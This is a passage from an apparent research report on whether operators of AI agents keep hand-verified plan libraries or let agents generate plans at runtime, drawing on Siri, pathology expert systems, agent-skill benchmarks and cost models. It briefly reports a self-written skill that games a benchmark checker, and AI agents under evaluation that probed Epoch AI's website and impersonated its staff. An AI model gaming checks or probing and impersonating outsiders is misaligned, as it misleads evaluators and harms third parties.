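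Regulation has slowed the change in some places, but not because anyone wanted hand-checked plans. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for introducing Siri AI while supporting rival assistants. iPhones and iPads in the EU would therefore not get the new version at first. Apple was also delaying Siri AI in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. Users in both places presumably still have an older Siri. Premise 5 is false there for now, but it could become true as soon as Apple and the regulators reach an agreement.

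Siri is close to the ideal case for erosion because people can ask it for anything, most of its mistakes do little harm, and a better chatbot is available on the same phone. Apple executives reportedly rejected extended conversations with Siri in the past, partly because they would be difficult to control. But Apple had no known duty to have a person check each response, and the old design mostly reflected what was possible when its engineers built it.

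Some of the dissatisfaction with Siri was about unreliability rather than a lack of flexibility. The Pixel Envy post complains that users could not tell where Siri's abilities ended, and that simple requests, such as replying to a text message, had stopped working. A database that worked reliably would have satisfied its writer. Some of the pressure to replace a library may therefore come from poor maintenance, which an operator can fix without giving a model more freedom.

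Voice assistants are well-known examples because they changed so visibly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often operators replace hand-built systems. That would take a survey like Gill's, starting from a list of systems built before language models became capable and including those nobody has changed since. Siri does show that a wealthy company can replace a hand-built design used by a huge number of people within four years of a strong rival appearing, and may do so even when a more cautious upgrade already works.

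### Hand-written rules in pathology laboratories

Medicine has kept hand-written rules more than most fields have. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which describes an expert system for Danish traffic law, reports that research on applying expert systems dwindled over the previous decade because machine learning was so successful. Medical diagnosis was an exception, with a low but steady output of papers. Published research is only a rough guide to what people use, but pathology laboratories also run many expert systems.

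Most of the evidence comes from Pacific Knowledge Systems, the company that grew out of PEIRS. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that customers at over 90 sites had built and were using more than 800 knowledge bases of hand-written rules. Together these produced over 28 million patient reports a year, more than 80 percent of which needed no human validation. The figures are undated and come largely from the company's own material, and Paul Compton, one of the originators of the method, owns a small share of the company.

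The arrangement avoids several of the problems that Gill identified. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, so the laboratory does not depend on a separate developer who might leave, and there is hardly any handover that could fail. Pathologists also use the system, which should make them more willing to accept it. Upkeep takes very little time. In one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, people spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. An average knowledge base produces about 35,000 reports a year, so even a small improvement in the comments can justify that effort.

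The method also depends on particular people to promote it. In every known industrial application except one, the person who promoted ripple-down rules already had direct experience of them. The exception is YAWL, an open-source workflow language that uses the rules to make decisions at particular points in a procedure, which is very similar to choosing a plan from a library. Even if the method works well, it could decline when the people who promote it retire. Commercial trouble can end its use sooner. Erudine, a company that used the same approach to rebuild old software and reportedly once had over 70 staff, is said to have failed because large customers did not pay their bills.

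Language models can also write comments on blood tests, an option that did not exist when PEIRS was in use. But these laboratories have much less reason to switch than Apple did. Their reports contain a limited set of measurements in a fixed format, while a voice assistant has to handle whatever people say to it. And if a laboratory spends ten hours a year adding rules, a model could save it only those ten hours, so switching would be worthwhile only if the model wrote noticeably better comments.

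## How well agents do with curated, self-written and no procedures

Premise 4 is that runtime generation becomes good and cheap enough to replace a library. In 2026 several research groups tested the quality part of this premise by giving agents the same tasks with and without written procedures. Procedures from people helped a lot. Procedures that agents wrote for themselves before starting work usually didn't help, although by October a method that tests and revises them had outperformed those from people on one benchmark. Agents with no procedures have also improved quickly, and some operators may find them good enough before they match agents that have procedures from people.

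### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set the pattern for this research. Each of its tasks has an instruction, an isolated computer environment containing the data, and a program that checks the result. In one task, the agent analyses a hedge fund's activity from its filings with the US securities regulator. Every task comes with curated skills, which must apply to a whole class of tasks and may not contain the answer or the exact commands that produce it. Agents attempt the tasks without skills, with the curated skills, or with skills an agent wrote beforehand.

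The first version, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Across 84 tasks, curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 points, from about 24 to 41 percent. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on five of the combinations, using GPT-5.2 and four Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). The success rate for those five fell by 1.3 points on average.

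The current version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, and curated skills raise the average from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on only three of these combinations, with much worse results than before:

| Agent and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
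| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

The agents without skills come closest in this table to runtime generation, because they work out their own steps as they go. The self-written condition tests whether an agent can write a good procedure before anyone has attempted the task, which is closer to substitution. The important gap for premise 4 is therefore the 18 to 25 points between no skills and curated skills.

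That gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. Reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submissions and rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. The skills were also unusually good, scoring 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale where published skills average 6.2. An operator with ordinary tasks and procedures should expect a smaller gain.

Curated skills helped most when they supplied facts that an agent could not easily guess. No agent completed the hedge-fund task without skills, but agents succeeded 68.5 percent of the time with a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next. Curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Skills of ordinary length added 21.5 points, while the longest added only 0.7,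 though only five tasks had skills that long. People who write plans for a library have good reason to make them long, to cover every contingency, but a language model may fail to follow a long plan that a BDI interpreter would execute as written.

### Why self-written skills did worse in the newer version

Li and colleagues changed the test, so the drop does not show that newer models write worse procedures. In February, the agent wrote down its procedure and then solved the task. In the current version, one session writes the skill and is told not to solve the task, and a fresh session receives the finished folder but none of the reasoning behind it. The tasks changed too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier 86-task snapshot of the benchmark, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments.

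Li and colleagues then read twelve runs with extreme results to find out what had gone wrong. In ten runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In a Claude Code run, the skill-writing session produced a correct 3D file, but it followed its instruction not to solve the task and used up the run before either agent could submit an answer. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, since the skill listed the exact parts of a web page that the checker would inspect.

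These problems make the self-written scores hard to interpret. An agent that doesn't read a skill should score about the same as it would without one, but the Codex and Gemini CLI agents scored 11 points lower. Missing runs can explain at most about three of those points. The rest may come from the set-up or from chance, so the full drop is not a reliable measure of how badly models write skills.

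One failure should still worry operators. A self-written skill for measuring a scanned object gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both agents that received the skill ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimetre reading as well.) Writing a procedure down turns one wrong guess into an error that every later run repeats. Hand-written plans carry the same risk, so somebody has to check them.

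### Finding the right skill among 34,000

SkillsBench puts the right skills directly in front of the agent. In April 2026, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the agent's job gradually more realistic. They collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under six conditions. Two of their three models had these success rates:

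| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| A search of the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The same search with the curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

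Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to three, partly because agents left useful skills unread. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49 percent of runs when they were directly available, and in 31 percent when Liu and colleagues mixed in distracting ones. A BDI interpreter cannot make this mistake because it checks every stored plan, whereas a language-model agent chooses which skills to open from a list of names and short descriptions. This weakness had eased by May 2026, when recent flagship agents were using the skills they received on SkillsBench in 90 to 99 percent of runs.

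Better loading would not help with the last two steps of the table, where the right procedure is hard to find or missing. Kimi K2.5, the third model, also did slightly worse when it searched the reduced collection than when it had no skills, at 19.8 against 21.8 percent. Even a collection of 34,000 skills was nearly useless for these tasks without the skills that people had curated for them.

Liu and colleagues also let the agents make a trial attempt at the task and then rewrite the skills they had found. This raised Claude's success rate from 40.1 to 48.2 percent when the collection included the curated skills, but made no real difference when it didn't. At the start of 2026, then, a strong model could adapt a procedure written by a person to a new case but could not make up for the lack of one.

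They also criticise SkillsBench. One task asks agents to find the days on which US rivers flooded, and its three curated skills name the data service to call, give the web address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. This is close to a worked solution, despite the benchmark's rules against this. Some of the 16-point average gain probably comes from skills like these. A plan library can legitimately be this specific, though, because the people writing it know which tasks it is for.

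### Tests in finance and with generated skills

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, August 2026) reported a similar comparison for investment management. Its twelve kinds of task include building a portfolio, checking whether it breaks a client's limits and extracting figures from company filings. Nine models made 17,820 attempts, which programs scored from 0 to 1. Excluding one model that scored zero every time, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. Writing their own skills roughly doubled the text the agents had to process and barely raised their scores.

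The curated package included tested programs for the calculations as well as advice, and the agents without skills had neither these programs nor the specialised finance tools. The biggest gain, from 0.247 to 0.719, was in a portfolio problem that depends on a table of 900 numbers, which models tend to corrupt slightly when they copy it. Curated skills made no difference in extracting standard figures from filings, which needs little calculation. These results suggest that ready-made procedures help most where a small error ruins the result. Because the package included programs, FinSkillBench is a poor test of written instructions, but it may be a better guide to plan libraries than SkillsBench is, since a stored plan is also something a program executes.

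*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced SkillGenBench, which separates writing a skill from using it. Six models wrote skills from software code or long documents, using five methods. The same model, MiniMax-2.5, then had three tries at each of 187 tasks. Without skills, it solved 13.8 percent of the code tasks and 23.4 percent of the document tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8 to 14.4 percent on code tasks and from 21.4 to 25.0 percent on document tasks. The margin of error on an overall score is about five points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

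This test included no human-written skills, so it cannot show that people would have done better. The generated skills may have fallen short because the models in the main experiment wrote them without seeing any test results. Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if the agent could pass it with a reference skill, which they had generated and then revised repeatedly using test results. An automated process could therefore find working procedures for these tasks when it had test results to work from.

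### Advice and confinement

In all of these experiments, the agent was free to ignore its skills. The experiments compare a free agent that has more information with one that has less, so a gain from skills doesn't prove that restricting an agent to those skills would help.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *s* of tasks when it has a suitable skill and a share *n* when it has none, and that a confined agent succeeds at the same rate *s* on the tasks its library covers and refuses the rest. If the library covers a share *c* of tasks, the confined agent completes *c* × *s* of all tasks, so it beats a free agent without skills only if *c* is greater than *n*/*s*. In SkillsBench, Codex succeeds on 66.5 percent of tasks with skills and 46.8 percent without, so the library would have to cover more than about 70 percent of tasks. A free agent that has the same library and improvises when nothing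 fits completes *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *n*. At 70 percent coverage, this is about 61 percent of tasks, against 47 percent for the confined agent.

As long as *n* is above zero and coverage is incomplete, the free agent with a library completes the most tasks. An operator who looks only at completed tasks will therefore keep the curated plans and add a generative fallback, which is how bypass begins. The case for confinement has to rest on the harm that failures cause, which these benchmarks don't measure; SkillsBench, for example, scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

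Putting the rules into a skill is a poor substitute for enforcing them. In HANDBOOK.md, a test on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, agents work under company policies in five business areas. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3 percent. Even if the shop's skill forbids refunds above the purchase price, the agent may still issue one unless the payment tool blocks it.

The benchmarks have other limits. SkillsBench reviewers check that skills are correct and useful, but this falls short of a check for harm. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that SkillsBench measures how effective skills are more than how well people manage a library over time, so it offers no evidence about upkeep. *Skill-Venus* (2026) argues that the gaps on SkillsBench are too small to easily distinguish real use of a skill from the agent's own ability.

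### Whether newer models need the procedures less

If newer models needed human procedures less, the gain from curated skills should shrink with each generation. The evidence is mixed. With the OpenHands agent software, the gain fell from 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 for Opus 4.8. On Codex, it rose from 14.1 points with GPT-5.2 to 19.7 with GPT-5.5, though the set of tasks had changed. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of independent runs updated in November, shows gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten of its 36 models. These are probably the ten largest gains, so they don't show whether gains are shrinking overall, but they do show that some late-2026 models still benefit a great deal.

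The success rate without skills has risen much more clearly. In February the best results were 31.3 percent without skills and 48.7 percent with them. In the current version, GPT-5.5 on OpenHands reaches 51.5 percent without any. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is only approximate, but today's best agent appears to do about as well unaided as the best agent of early 2026 did with human help. An operator deciding whether to drop a library may care more about the unaided success rate than about the remaining gap. If the shop can tolerate one failed refund in fifty, it will drop its library when an unaided agent reaches that standard, even if the same agent with forty good plans would fail only once in two hundred.

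Machine-written procedures have improved too, once the machine can test them. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks in October. The model solved 45.5 percent without skills, 42.9 percent with skills it wrote beforehand and 56.4 percent with curated human skills. In their method, an agent studies the failed attempts, drafts a revised skill, tries it out and submits it to a separate reviewing agent. After at most four drafts per skill, the success rate was 60.7 percent, higher than with the human skills.

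Curated skills still did better in some fields, leading by 11 points in finance, 10 in science and 17 in cybersecurity. Machine-written skills led by 52 points in mathematics, but that field had only five tasks. The comparison also slightly favours the machine-written skills, because the method could revise each one in response to this particular model's failures, whereas people wrote the curated skills for agents in general. The method needs a program that can reliably score the results, and it processes nearly nine million tokens (fragments of text) per skill, so it would make little sense to run it for each routine request, such as a refund. An operator could run it overnight to fill a library, so the result is strong evidence for substitution but only indirect evidence for runtime generation.

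For work without any prepared procedures, the most dramatic evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index. It gives agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay, and human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the earlier results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* the latest one:

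| Agent's model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Some of it comes from better software around the models, but an operator can use that software too. Freelance projects vary so much that hardly anyone would try to write a plan library for them, so the index mainly measures how fast agents are improving on tasks libraries don't cover. This supports premise 4 as it applies to bypass, but it is weaker evidence about abandonment because the index doesn't compare agents with a library on work the library handles well. Judges also still prefer the professional's work in most projects, and a client can reject a bad design before it does any harm.

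The trend clearly favours premise 4. For tasks where mistakes do little harm or a program can catch them, the evidence is fairly strong that agents will soon do without human procedures or write adequate ones themselves, and model prices are also falling. This may happen sooner for routine tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Specialists would need over an hour for about four-fifths of the tasks in the first version of SkillsBench, and a standard refund is much easier than that. GPT-6 Luna already solved 33 of SkillsBench's 83 tasks at least four times out of five without a skill. For payments, drug doses and other irreversible actions, the evidence is weak in both directions, because a success rate does not measure how bad the failures are.

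## The economics of writing plans in advance or at runtime

Premise 4 also requires runtime generation to be cheap enough. It probably already is for many tasks, since a model can work out a standard refund for a few cents or less. But the model's price usually matters less to an operator than the cost of mistakes, if the library has a plan for the task, or the cost of staff, if it has none. An operator who simply minimises costs will keep fewer plans as models improve, and the remaining ones will mainly cover tasks that are very common or very dangerous.

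### What pushes operators towards generation

An agent earns nothing from requests it refuses because its plan library doesn't cover them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will also make many new tasks worth attempting, because trying them will cost so little. For example, the online shop's agent could write to thirty suppliers to find one customer a lid for a discontinued kettle. The shop would never pay an employee to do that, or to write a plan for it. If the argument is right, generating plans cheaply at runtime will create demand that no library covers. This is a prediction, but the rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index shows that agents can now do some paid work without a prepared plan.

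Libraries also delay new products, because somebody has to write and check a plan before the agent can handle a new kind of request. AT&T's configurator and Siri both had this problem, but neither example includes an estimate of lost sales, so the strength of this pressure is hard to judge.

The people who can write good plans may be scarce. Digital, for example, had too few trained people to maintain a second expert system alongside XCON. Writing plans also takes experts away from other work they could do for the operator. This pressure varies a lot between fields, though, since pathologists learned to write ripple-down rules in a few days.

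A company that prefers verified plans may still loosen them because it expects its competitors to do so. Google introduced Deep Research, an agent that plans its own web searches and writes a report, and OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied it, as Shahidi and colleagues point out. ChatGPT put similar competitive pressure on Apple to replace Siri. I expect companies to loosen their plans most where customers can easily see what an agent can do but not how often it goes wrong.

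Falling model prices are the best measured of these pressures. How much they matter depends on the other costs in the operator's decision.

### When a stored plan pays for itself

Consider one kind of task that an agent performs *n* times a year. A hand-verified plan for it costs the operator *c* a year to write, check and maintain, with the cost of writing spread over the plan's life. If the agent generates a plan each time instead, every run costs an extra *k*. Suppose generated plans also fail more often, by an extra share *d* of runs, and each failure costs the operator *L* on average. Generation then saves *c* a year but adds *n* × (*k* + *d* × *L*). The stored plan is cheaper if the task runs more than

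*n*\* = *c* / (*k* + *d* × *L*)

times a year. The numbers below are only illustrative, with *c* at $2,000 throughout.

| Case | *k* | *d* | *L* | Break-even runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | $0.50 | 2% | $50 | about 1,330 |
| Same task, with a cheaper and more reliable model | $0.04 | 1% | $50 | about 3,700 |
| Dangerous task, with the better model | $0.04 | 1% | $50,000 | about 4 |

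In the first case, the extra failures cost $1.00 a run and the extra computing $0.50. Halving the failure rate would raise the break-even point to 2,000 runs, and so would making the computing free. With the better model, failures account for $0.50 of the $0.54 extra cost per run, so making the model free would raise the break-even point only from 3,700 runs to 4,000.

The assumed computing costs are plausible. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cost about $0.42 per question on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and at most about $0.04 per question on simpler questions about company accounts. The yearly cost of a plan is harder to estimate. The assumed $2,000 would pay for 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, which is probably too much for a simple refund plan. At $200 a year, the first two break-even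 points fall to about 130 and 370 runs.

The extra failure rate varies even more. If it were 20 percent, which is close to the gap on SkillsBench between agents with and without curated skills, the first break-even point would fall to about 190 runs, though processing a refund is much easier than the SkillsBench tasks.

The extra failure rate can also be negative. If return rules have changed and nobody has updated the stored plan, for example, generation may fail less often, and a large *L* becomes a reason to generate. High stakes therefore favour a hand-verified library only while its plans are more reliable than those the model would write.

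For dangerous tasks, an operator may be unable to tell which method is cheaper. Suppose the $50,000 task runs 100 times a year and the stored plan almost never fails. Generation is cheaper only if it fails less than about once in 2,500 runs. To be 95 percent confident of that, the operator would need about 7,500 runs without a failure, which would take 75 years. A simulator could do the runs much faster, but they would be good evidence only if it reproduced the situations in which the model would fail. A cautious operator therefore has a good reason to keep the plan even if the model has never made a mistake.

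### How fast model prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

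The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate may be more relevant to routine work, since models have been able to handle simple requests for some time.

Other studies found smaller price falls because they measured prices differently. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how list prices changed for a given level of capability across the whole market, not just for the cheapest model that reaches it. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price fell by about 40 percent a year, or between 29 and 59 percent depending on the method, with no fall in the last seven months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives heavily used models more weight, estimates a fall of about 70 percent a year. It also reports that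 the average price buyers paid fell by only 17 percent, presumably because many of them chose better models instead of spending less.

The next table applies each rate for one year to the first case above, leaving the failure rate at 2 percent.

| What the estimate measures | Fall in a year | *k* after a year | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) | $0.04 | 1,930 |
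| The same, two years after a model first reached it | 79% (4.7-fold) | $0.11 | 1,810 |
| Price of capability, weighted by use | 70% (3.3-fold) | $0.15 | 1,740 |
| Price of capability, from list prices | 40% (1.7-fold) | $0.30 | 1,540 |
| Average price that buyers paid | 17% (1.2-fold) | $0.42 | 1,410 |

The highest estimate of *k* is about eleven times the lowest, but the break-even points differ by little more than a third. Reliability will therefore decide most cases, whichever estimate is right.

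An operator needs to know the cost of a completed task, which these estimates also don't quite measure. A newer model may cost less per token but use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the cost of passing one mathematics benchmark fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost of passing another fell about 3.2-fold. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, too few to test that estimate.

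A reader of Roodman and Bye's post objected that real work also needs retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected the price of these to fall much more slowly than the model's price. The formula supports the objection. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends one minute checking each generated plan, that adds $0.50 to every run, which slightly exceeds the saving from a 13-fold fall in the model's price. Another reader suggested that prices are low partly because AI companies are selling at a loss, in which case some of the fall could reverse.

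An operator also has to change models to get most of the savings. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found a fall of 14 percent a year, but a rise of about 11 percent a year when prices were weighted by use, because the launch prices of two popular models increased. Each change of model also requires retesting the agent, and there is much less to retest if the model only selects stored plans and fills in the blanks.

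### Which plans an operator would keep

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day of 10,000 kinds, with frequencies that follow the same 1/rank pattern as before. If a plan must run 1,330 times a year to break even, about 28 plans are worth keeping, and they cover 40 percent of requests. If it must run 3,700 times, only ten are worth keeping, and they cover 30 percent. If the agent generates plans for everything else, the result is bypass, even though each decision to retire a plan was sensible.

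The library might also disappear suddenly. With the first set of numbers, the 28 plans save the shop about $164,000 a year after their own costs. With the second, the remaining ten save about $39,000. The plans also share costs, such as a test system and the salary of somebody who knows how the whole library works. If these shared costs come to $50,000 a year, the library still saves about $114,000 in the first case but loses about $11,000 in the second. The shop would then abandon all ten plans at once, even though each covers its own costs.

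Dangerous tasks are different because, at $50,000 per failure, a plan pays for itself if the agent uses it about once a quarter. Rarely used plans are harder to test, so they may cost more, but even a plan that costs $20,000 a year would break even at about 40 runs a year. A bank could reasonably let its agent improvise answers about opening hours but keep a verified plan for reversing a large transfer.

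Between the first two cases, the extra cost of generation falls from $1.50 to $0.54 a run. If the yearly cost of a plan fell by the same proportion, from $2,000 to $720, the break-even point would not change. Below $720, the shop would want more plans than it started with. A model that drafts plans saves only the cost of writing them, so whether cheap models shrink a hand-verified library depends on how much of a plan's cost is human checking.

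### When there is no plan

For an uncovered request, the operator can let the agent generate a plan, pass the request to a person or refuse it. Let *g* be the cost of generation and *f* its failure rate, and let *h* and *e* be the same figures for a person. Generation costs *g* + *f* × *L* on average and a person costs *h* + *e* × *L*. If the person is more reliable, generation is still cheaper as long as

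*L* < (*h* − *g*) / (*f* − *e*).

Suppose a person spends ten minutes on a task at $30 an hour, or $5, and fails 2 percent of the time. The agent spends $0.50 on generating a plan and fails 5 percent of the time. The agent is then cheaper for any task on which a failure costs less than $150. A 13-fold fall in the model's price raises that limit only to about $165, but if the agent's failure rate also fell to 3 percent, the limit would be nearly $500. Most of the possible saving comes from not paying the person, and was already available at the older prices. The incentive to save that labor is stronger than the incentive to replace existing plans.

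People are still more reliable at some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Shop requests are probably easier than research work, so the gap between people and models might be much smaller in a shop.

Refusing a request costs the shop little except the lost sale. If a completed request earns $5 and generating a plan costs $0.04, an agent that fails 5 percent of the time is worth using when a failure costs less than about $94. For a request that earns $1, the limit is about $18. The shop would never pass the $1 request to an employee who costs $5 per request, so it has to choose between generating a plan and refusing. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such small tasks worthwhile.

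It makes sense for an operator to generate plans at runtime for harmless requests and send dangerous ones to people, provided the agent can tell them apart. This can be difficult, since a customer's message about a cracked kettle may also mention a scald. One solution is to limit the damage without relying on the agent's judgement. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $50, a mistaken refund can't cost the shop more than that, whether a person or the agent wrote the plan. Hard limits like this make generating plans at runtime safer, which weakens the economic case for verifying them.

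### Reusing plans to save computation

Planning from scratch each time wastes effort when tasks repeat, which gives operators a reason to store plans even if they don't care about safety. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that does this automatically:

1. A small, cheap model reduces the request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation".
2. If a stored template has the same keyword, a small model adapts it to the new request, for example by filling in the company and the year.
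3. Otherwise a large model writes a new plan. If the plan works, the system removes the names and numbers and stores the rest as a template.

Using stored plans cut costs by 50 percent and waiting time by 27 percent on average, while the agent kept about 97 percent of its accuracy. On the GAIA questions, the bill fell from $69.02 to $16.27, and the agent got 61 answers right instead of 62. A small model that planned without them cost $3.16 but got 32 right. With stored plans, a cheap model could evidently do much of what had required an expensive one.

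The savings depend on how often tasks repeat. On the questions about company accounts, the agent found a matching template 46 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted similar keywords as matches, the loosest setting raised the match rate to 64 percent and halved the bill, but accuracy fell from 85.5 to 77 percent. That saved at most about 11 cents per additional wrong answer, too little to justify the errors if anybody relies on the answers. An operator who loosens a hand-verified plan's conditions to raise coverage makes a similar trade.

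Robots and other embodied agents may repeat themselves even more. *AgenticCache* (2026) reports that plans in such tasks tend to recur in the same order, so an agent can often look up its next plan instead of asking a model. Ordinary caching still involves many model calls while the agent works, but a program that runs a complete stored plan can avoid most of them.

So it makes economic sense to store plans for repetitive work, but not necessarily to have a person check them. The agent in these tests wrote its own templates and kept the ones that gave correct answers. A deployed agent often won't know whether its answer was correct, and even a plan that sends a payment to the right customer can leak personal data. Caching is a form of substitution, as this report uses the term, because it lowers the computing cost of generated plans without adding any human work, which makes them stronger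 competition for verified ones.

A cache would still be a good starting point for an operator who wanted to verify plans by hand. In one of the tests, the agent ended up with 46 templates and was reusing them for 48 percent of questions. At an hour each, a person could check all of them in little more than a week, using the usage records to decide which to check first.

### Losses that fall on other people

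The formula counts only the losses that the operator pays for. Suppose a failure does $50,000 of damage but costs the operator $500, because the victims can't trace it or can't afford to sue. With the better model, the operator breaks even at about 400 runs a year, but would break even at four if the operator had to pay for all the damage. For any task that runs between four and 400 times a year, the operator saves money by dropping the plan, even though it is worth keeping once the victims' losses are counted. Liability and regulation can make the operator pay for some of this damage.

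Epoch AI faced such a problem in October 2026, when AI agents that another organisation was evaluating probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents did not get access to private data, but Epoch AI still had to deal with the incident.

Agents can burden other people even when they work perfectly. According to Shahidi and colleagues, AI has made job applications so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times more than in previous years. Each applicant has a good reason to send more, and employers have to sort through them all. Hand verification would not help much, since a verified plan for sending applications would flood employers just as much.

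An operator can also care too much about a loss. If the shop refunds $50 too much, it loses $50 and the customer gains it. If it wrongly refuses a $50 refund, it keeps the customer's money, though it may lose that gain if the customer complains or shops elsewhere. A shop that checks plans only to protect its own income will look much harder for excessive refunds than for wrongful refusals.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

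RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives an idea of how large these incentives could become. It simulates growth from 2025 to 2045 in two possible economies. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never works independently. In Agent World, one AI agent can do the work of one to ten people in production, or of up to twenty in research, and investment in computing creates more agents.

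| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

In 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, Agent World's economy in 2045 was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A small number of simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's, which is still a very large difference. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2 percent of simulations, mostly when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

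The assumptions favor agents. Sytsma assumes that the safety problems have been solved, that agents can fully replace human workers, and that displaced workers cause no economic disruption. The model also leaves out competition between countries. Several of its most important inputs, such as how much computing an agent needs, are guesses that span a very wide range. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the possible gains, so it is not a forecast.

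An economy of agents restricted to plan libraries would fit neither world. Such agents could take over much routine production because they work without a person at every step, but nobody can write a verified plan for a discovery that has not happened. In RAND's model, the largest gains come from research. Growth rose only modestly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but dramatically when they made up more than 90 percent. RAND's figures are therefore probably of little use for estimating the cost of keeping verified plans for refunds or bank transfers. They suggest that the pressure to let agents plan for themselves will be strongest in research, where a library would have the lowest coverage.

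Sytsma also calculated that, to make up for slower growth until 2045, Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers that a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a real chance of catastrophe. But getting one month sooner to the point at which agents can multiply themselves was worth about 5 percent of a year's output, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A company that gets there first could keep part of that gain, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else.

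## Why many operators keep fixed workflows

Premise 5 is that nothing, such as a law or an insurer, keeps the restriction in place. It fails only where something would make operators keep the plans after models became good enough. Most of the development teams that researchers interviewed in 2025 made their agents follow steps that people had laid out, but those teams worried mainly about unreliable models, so their practice doesn't show that premise 5 is false. Liability, rules on approving changes, audits and security can all give operators a reason to keep the plans even when models are good enough, but each applies less widely than it seems to.

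### Agents in production in 2025

The best evidence about practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025). The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots, and ran an online survey of agent builders. Of the survey's 306 valid responses, the main findings use only the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

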